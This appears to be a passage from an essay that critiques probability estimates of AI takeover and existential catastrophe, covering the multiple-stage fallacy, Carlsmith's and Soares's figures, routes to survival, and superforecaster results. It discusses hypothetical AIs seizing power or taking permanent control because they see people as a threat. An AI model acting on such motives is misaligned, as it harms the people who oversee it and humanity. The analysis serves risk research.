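If we divide an event into enough stages and give each a moderate probability, the product will be small whatever the event is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast at the start may have been reasonable. The mistake was to keep the later probabilities low even after Trump had passed the earlier stages.

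Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that every earlier stage has happened, but it is difficult to imagine a world where they have properly. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, three stages on the way to disaster each have a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. We don't know which is true, so each stage looks like 50% on its own, and the product is 12.5%. But once the first stage has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second stage has an 82% chance and, if that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct answer is therefore 36.5%, almost three times as high.

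Yudkowsky has two further complaints. People forget that an event may happen without passing through every stage on the list, and they tend to choose moderate probabilities when they are unsure. Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog made all three mistakes in his own estimate, which has five stages:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

The figures are the probabilities that somebody builds AIs that could decide to seize power, that ordinary training fails to align them, that better methods also fail, that people don't shut the AIs down after a near miss, and that the AIs are able to defeat humanity. Harms objects that the list leaves out people using an obedient AI to do something terrible, a risk the blogger estimated separately at 8%. The list also doesn't properly cover a gradual loss of control to AIs that outcompete us.

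Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge. He replied that he had estimated each stage assuming the earlier ones had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things must be true for an argument to hold. Carlsmith made a similar reply in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, where he wrote that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many conditions it depends on. He also tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. This is a fairly weak check, since he already knew the answer from the longer version.

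Soares's figures for the same three premises are better evidence about where the disagreement lies. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gives 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Assuming somebody builds the systems, Soares's probability of catastrophe is 90% and Carlsmith's is 7%. Both multiplied the same number of stages, so the difference must come from their views about AI rather than from the method. For example, Soares expects a system that can reason deeply enough to design tiny self-replicating machines and could use them to kill everyone at once. Carlsmith doubts that such abilities would usually arrive suddenly, and cites the first aeroplanes, which flew only a few hundred feet.

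One commenter on the *Draft report* found 5% implausible because it means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster by 2070. But 35 of those 95 points come from the chance that nobody will be able to build the systems by then.

### Counting ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
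- Humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- People can reliably detect and disable the AIs that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes to survival fail, so the paper multiplies their chances of failing, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each route has a 50% chance of saving us, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. It rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and falls to one in ten thousand if each has a 90% chance. Someone who gives the four routes chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% gets a 21.6% probability of destruction.

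*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) concludes that the risk is hard to keep below about 5%. If there is an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, the other two routes to survival still need a combined 75% chance of success to bring the risk down to 5%. The paper describes this approach as a reversal of the usual debate, because we begin by assuming that powerful AI will destroy us and then look for reasons it might not.

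The reversal is useful because optimists have to explain what they expect to save us, but it has the same problem as multiplying stages. Suppose we divide the third route into four: the AI likes us, ignores us, keeps us in a reserve, or lets us settle on planets it doesn't want. If each of these also has a 50% chance once the routes before it have failed, the probability of destruction falls from 6.25% to 0.8%. As with Keynes's book, describing the possibilities in more detail changes the answer even though we have learned nothing new.

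Other ways of dividing the question raise the estimate. Harms gives the deliberately silly example of a forecaster who divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each. The total risk is then 63%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes this opposite error, in which small overestimates for many separate ways an event could happen add up to a large one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne seriously argue that small risks will accumulate, because their question covers a few thousand years and no safety method is perfect. A risk of 0.1% a year would reach 63% in a thousand years if every year brought a new and independent danger. But if the danger depends mainly on whether the first very powerful AIs have acceptable goals, surviving the early years would make the later ones much safer.

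Non-consuming AIs appear in the paper under the third route, as "AI indifference". Such an AI might care only about obscure mathematical questions, for example, or leave to explore space. This probably wouldn't save us, according to the paper, partly because most goals need scarce resources and more capable organisms tend to use more of them. This is the counting argument's usefulness premise, supported by a comparison to living things instead of a count. The paper also acknowledges that AIs that have taken control might use fewer resources than they could and leave people to flourish in something like a wildlife refuge.

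Critics of the paper have defended the third route. One points out that instrumental convergence may not be strong enough to make AIs cause a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that people could deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves, and stress that alignment would have to last for thousands of years. Deterrence matters most for an AI with a satiable goal, because such an AI has little to gain from a fight and may only want to be left alone.

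The paper's figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "survive" in a special sense. In their sense, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. If AIs took permanent political control but left people free in their personal lives, they would say that humanity had survived, while Carlsmith would almost certainly call it an existential catastrophe.

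### Three illustrative cases

We can now compare the probability that a powerful AI takes everything with the probability that it leaves nearly everything alone. The inputs are invented to show how the assumptions affect the result, and all three cases are about an AI that would succeed if it tried to take over. Its goal is one of three kinds:

- **Acceptable.** Humans stay in control and decide how much the AI uses. There is an even chance that they have it use nearly everything within reach, and otherwise it uses a negligible share.
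- **Unacceptable and insatiable.** The AI takes over and uses nearly everything.
- **Unacceptable and satiable.** The AI uses a negligible share, but there is a 50% chance that it takes permanent control anyway, because it sees people as a threat.

In the pessimistic count, the odds of an acceptable goal are one to a million, and 99% of unacceptable goals are insatiable. The strong-selection case starts from the same count, but training multiplies the odds of an acceptable goal by nine million, or about 23 doublings. In the satiable case, training does not favour acceptable goals, but 90% of unacceptable goals are satiable.

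| | Pessimistic count | Strong selection | Satiable goals with a threat motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal is acceptable | 0.0001% | 90% | 0.0001% |
| Goal is unacceptable and insatiable | 99% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Goal is unacceptable and satiable | 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| **AI uses nearly everything** | 99% | 55% | 10% |
| **AI leaves nearly everything** | 1% | 45% | 90% |
| **Catastrophic outcome** | 99.5% | 10% | 55% |

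With strong selection, the AI is more likely than not to use nearly everything, but the chance of a catastrophe for people is 10%. With satiable goals, the AI is nine times as likely to leave the resources as to take them, but a catastrophe is more likely than not. Someone who knew only how much the AI would use could easily misjudge which case is safer for people.

In the satiable case, the probability of catastrophe depends on how likely the AI is to see people as a threat. If that chance were 10% instead of 50%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 55% to 19%. If it were 90%, the probability would rise to 91%. The figures for resource use would stay the same. With strong selection, resource use depends on what people want. If they always chose to use very little, the chance that the AI uses nearly everything would fall from 55% to about 10%, and the risk to people would not change.

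If Greenblatt is right that the chance of extinction after a takeover is 25%, the probability of extinction is about 25%, 2.5% and 14% in the three cases. The 14% may be too high, because much of his estimate comes from the possibility that industrial growth makes Earth uninhabitable, and an AI with a satiable goal has less use for industry.

These cases also leave out the chance that nobody builds such a powerful AI, or that people stop it. If the chance that an AI able to take over ever exists were only 50%, the probabilities of catastrophe would halve, to about 50%, 5% and 27%. The weights for averaging the three cases should come from evidence about what training does to goals and what would make an AI feel threatened. Weighting the cases equally would apply the principle of indifference again.

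### What forecasters have been asked

A group of superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, estimated the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. In results from 2023, they were far more optimistic than he was about the later premises.

| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
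| All six premises | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' figures for these three premises multiply to 0.5%. Even if they were certain of the other three, the product for all six would be half their overall estimate of 1%. Group figures don't have to multiply exactly, because the typical answers to different questions may come from different people. Still, the gap shows how much a group's estimate can depend on whether we multiply its separate answers or ask for the overall probability directly.

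The wording of the question also matters. The same group gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that, if it arrived by then, it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, more than twice their answer for Carlsmith's premises, although the later date explains some of the difference. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the same people might answer differently now.

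Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. Part of the gap between his estimate and theirs comes from the last premise, to which they gave 40%. If we count permanent disempowerment as catastrophic by definition, we can drop that premise. Carlsmith's total then rises only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while the superforecasters' rises from 1% to 2.5% (1% divided by 0.4), so his estimate is about twice theirs instead of about five times.

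None of these questions is about how much of the available resources an AI would use. A forecaster who expects AIs to fill the galaxy on humanity's behalf and one who expects them to leave the stars unused could both answer 1%. The 40% is similarly ambiguous, since some superforecasters may have thought that people would live well without power, and others that the AIs would do something valuable with everything they took.
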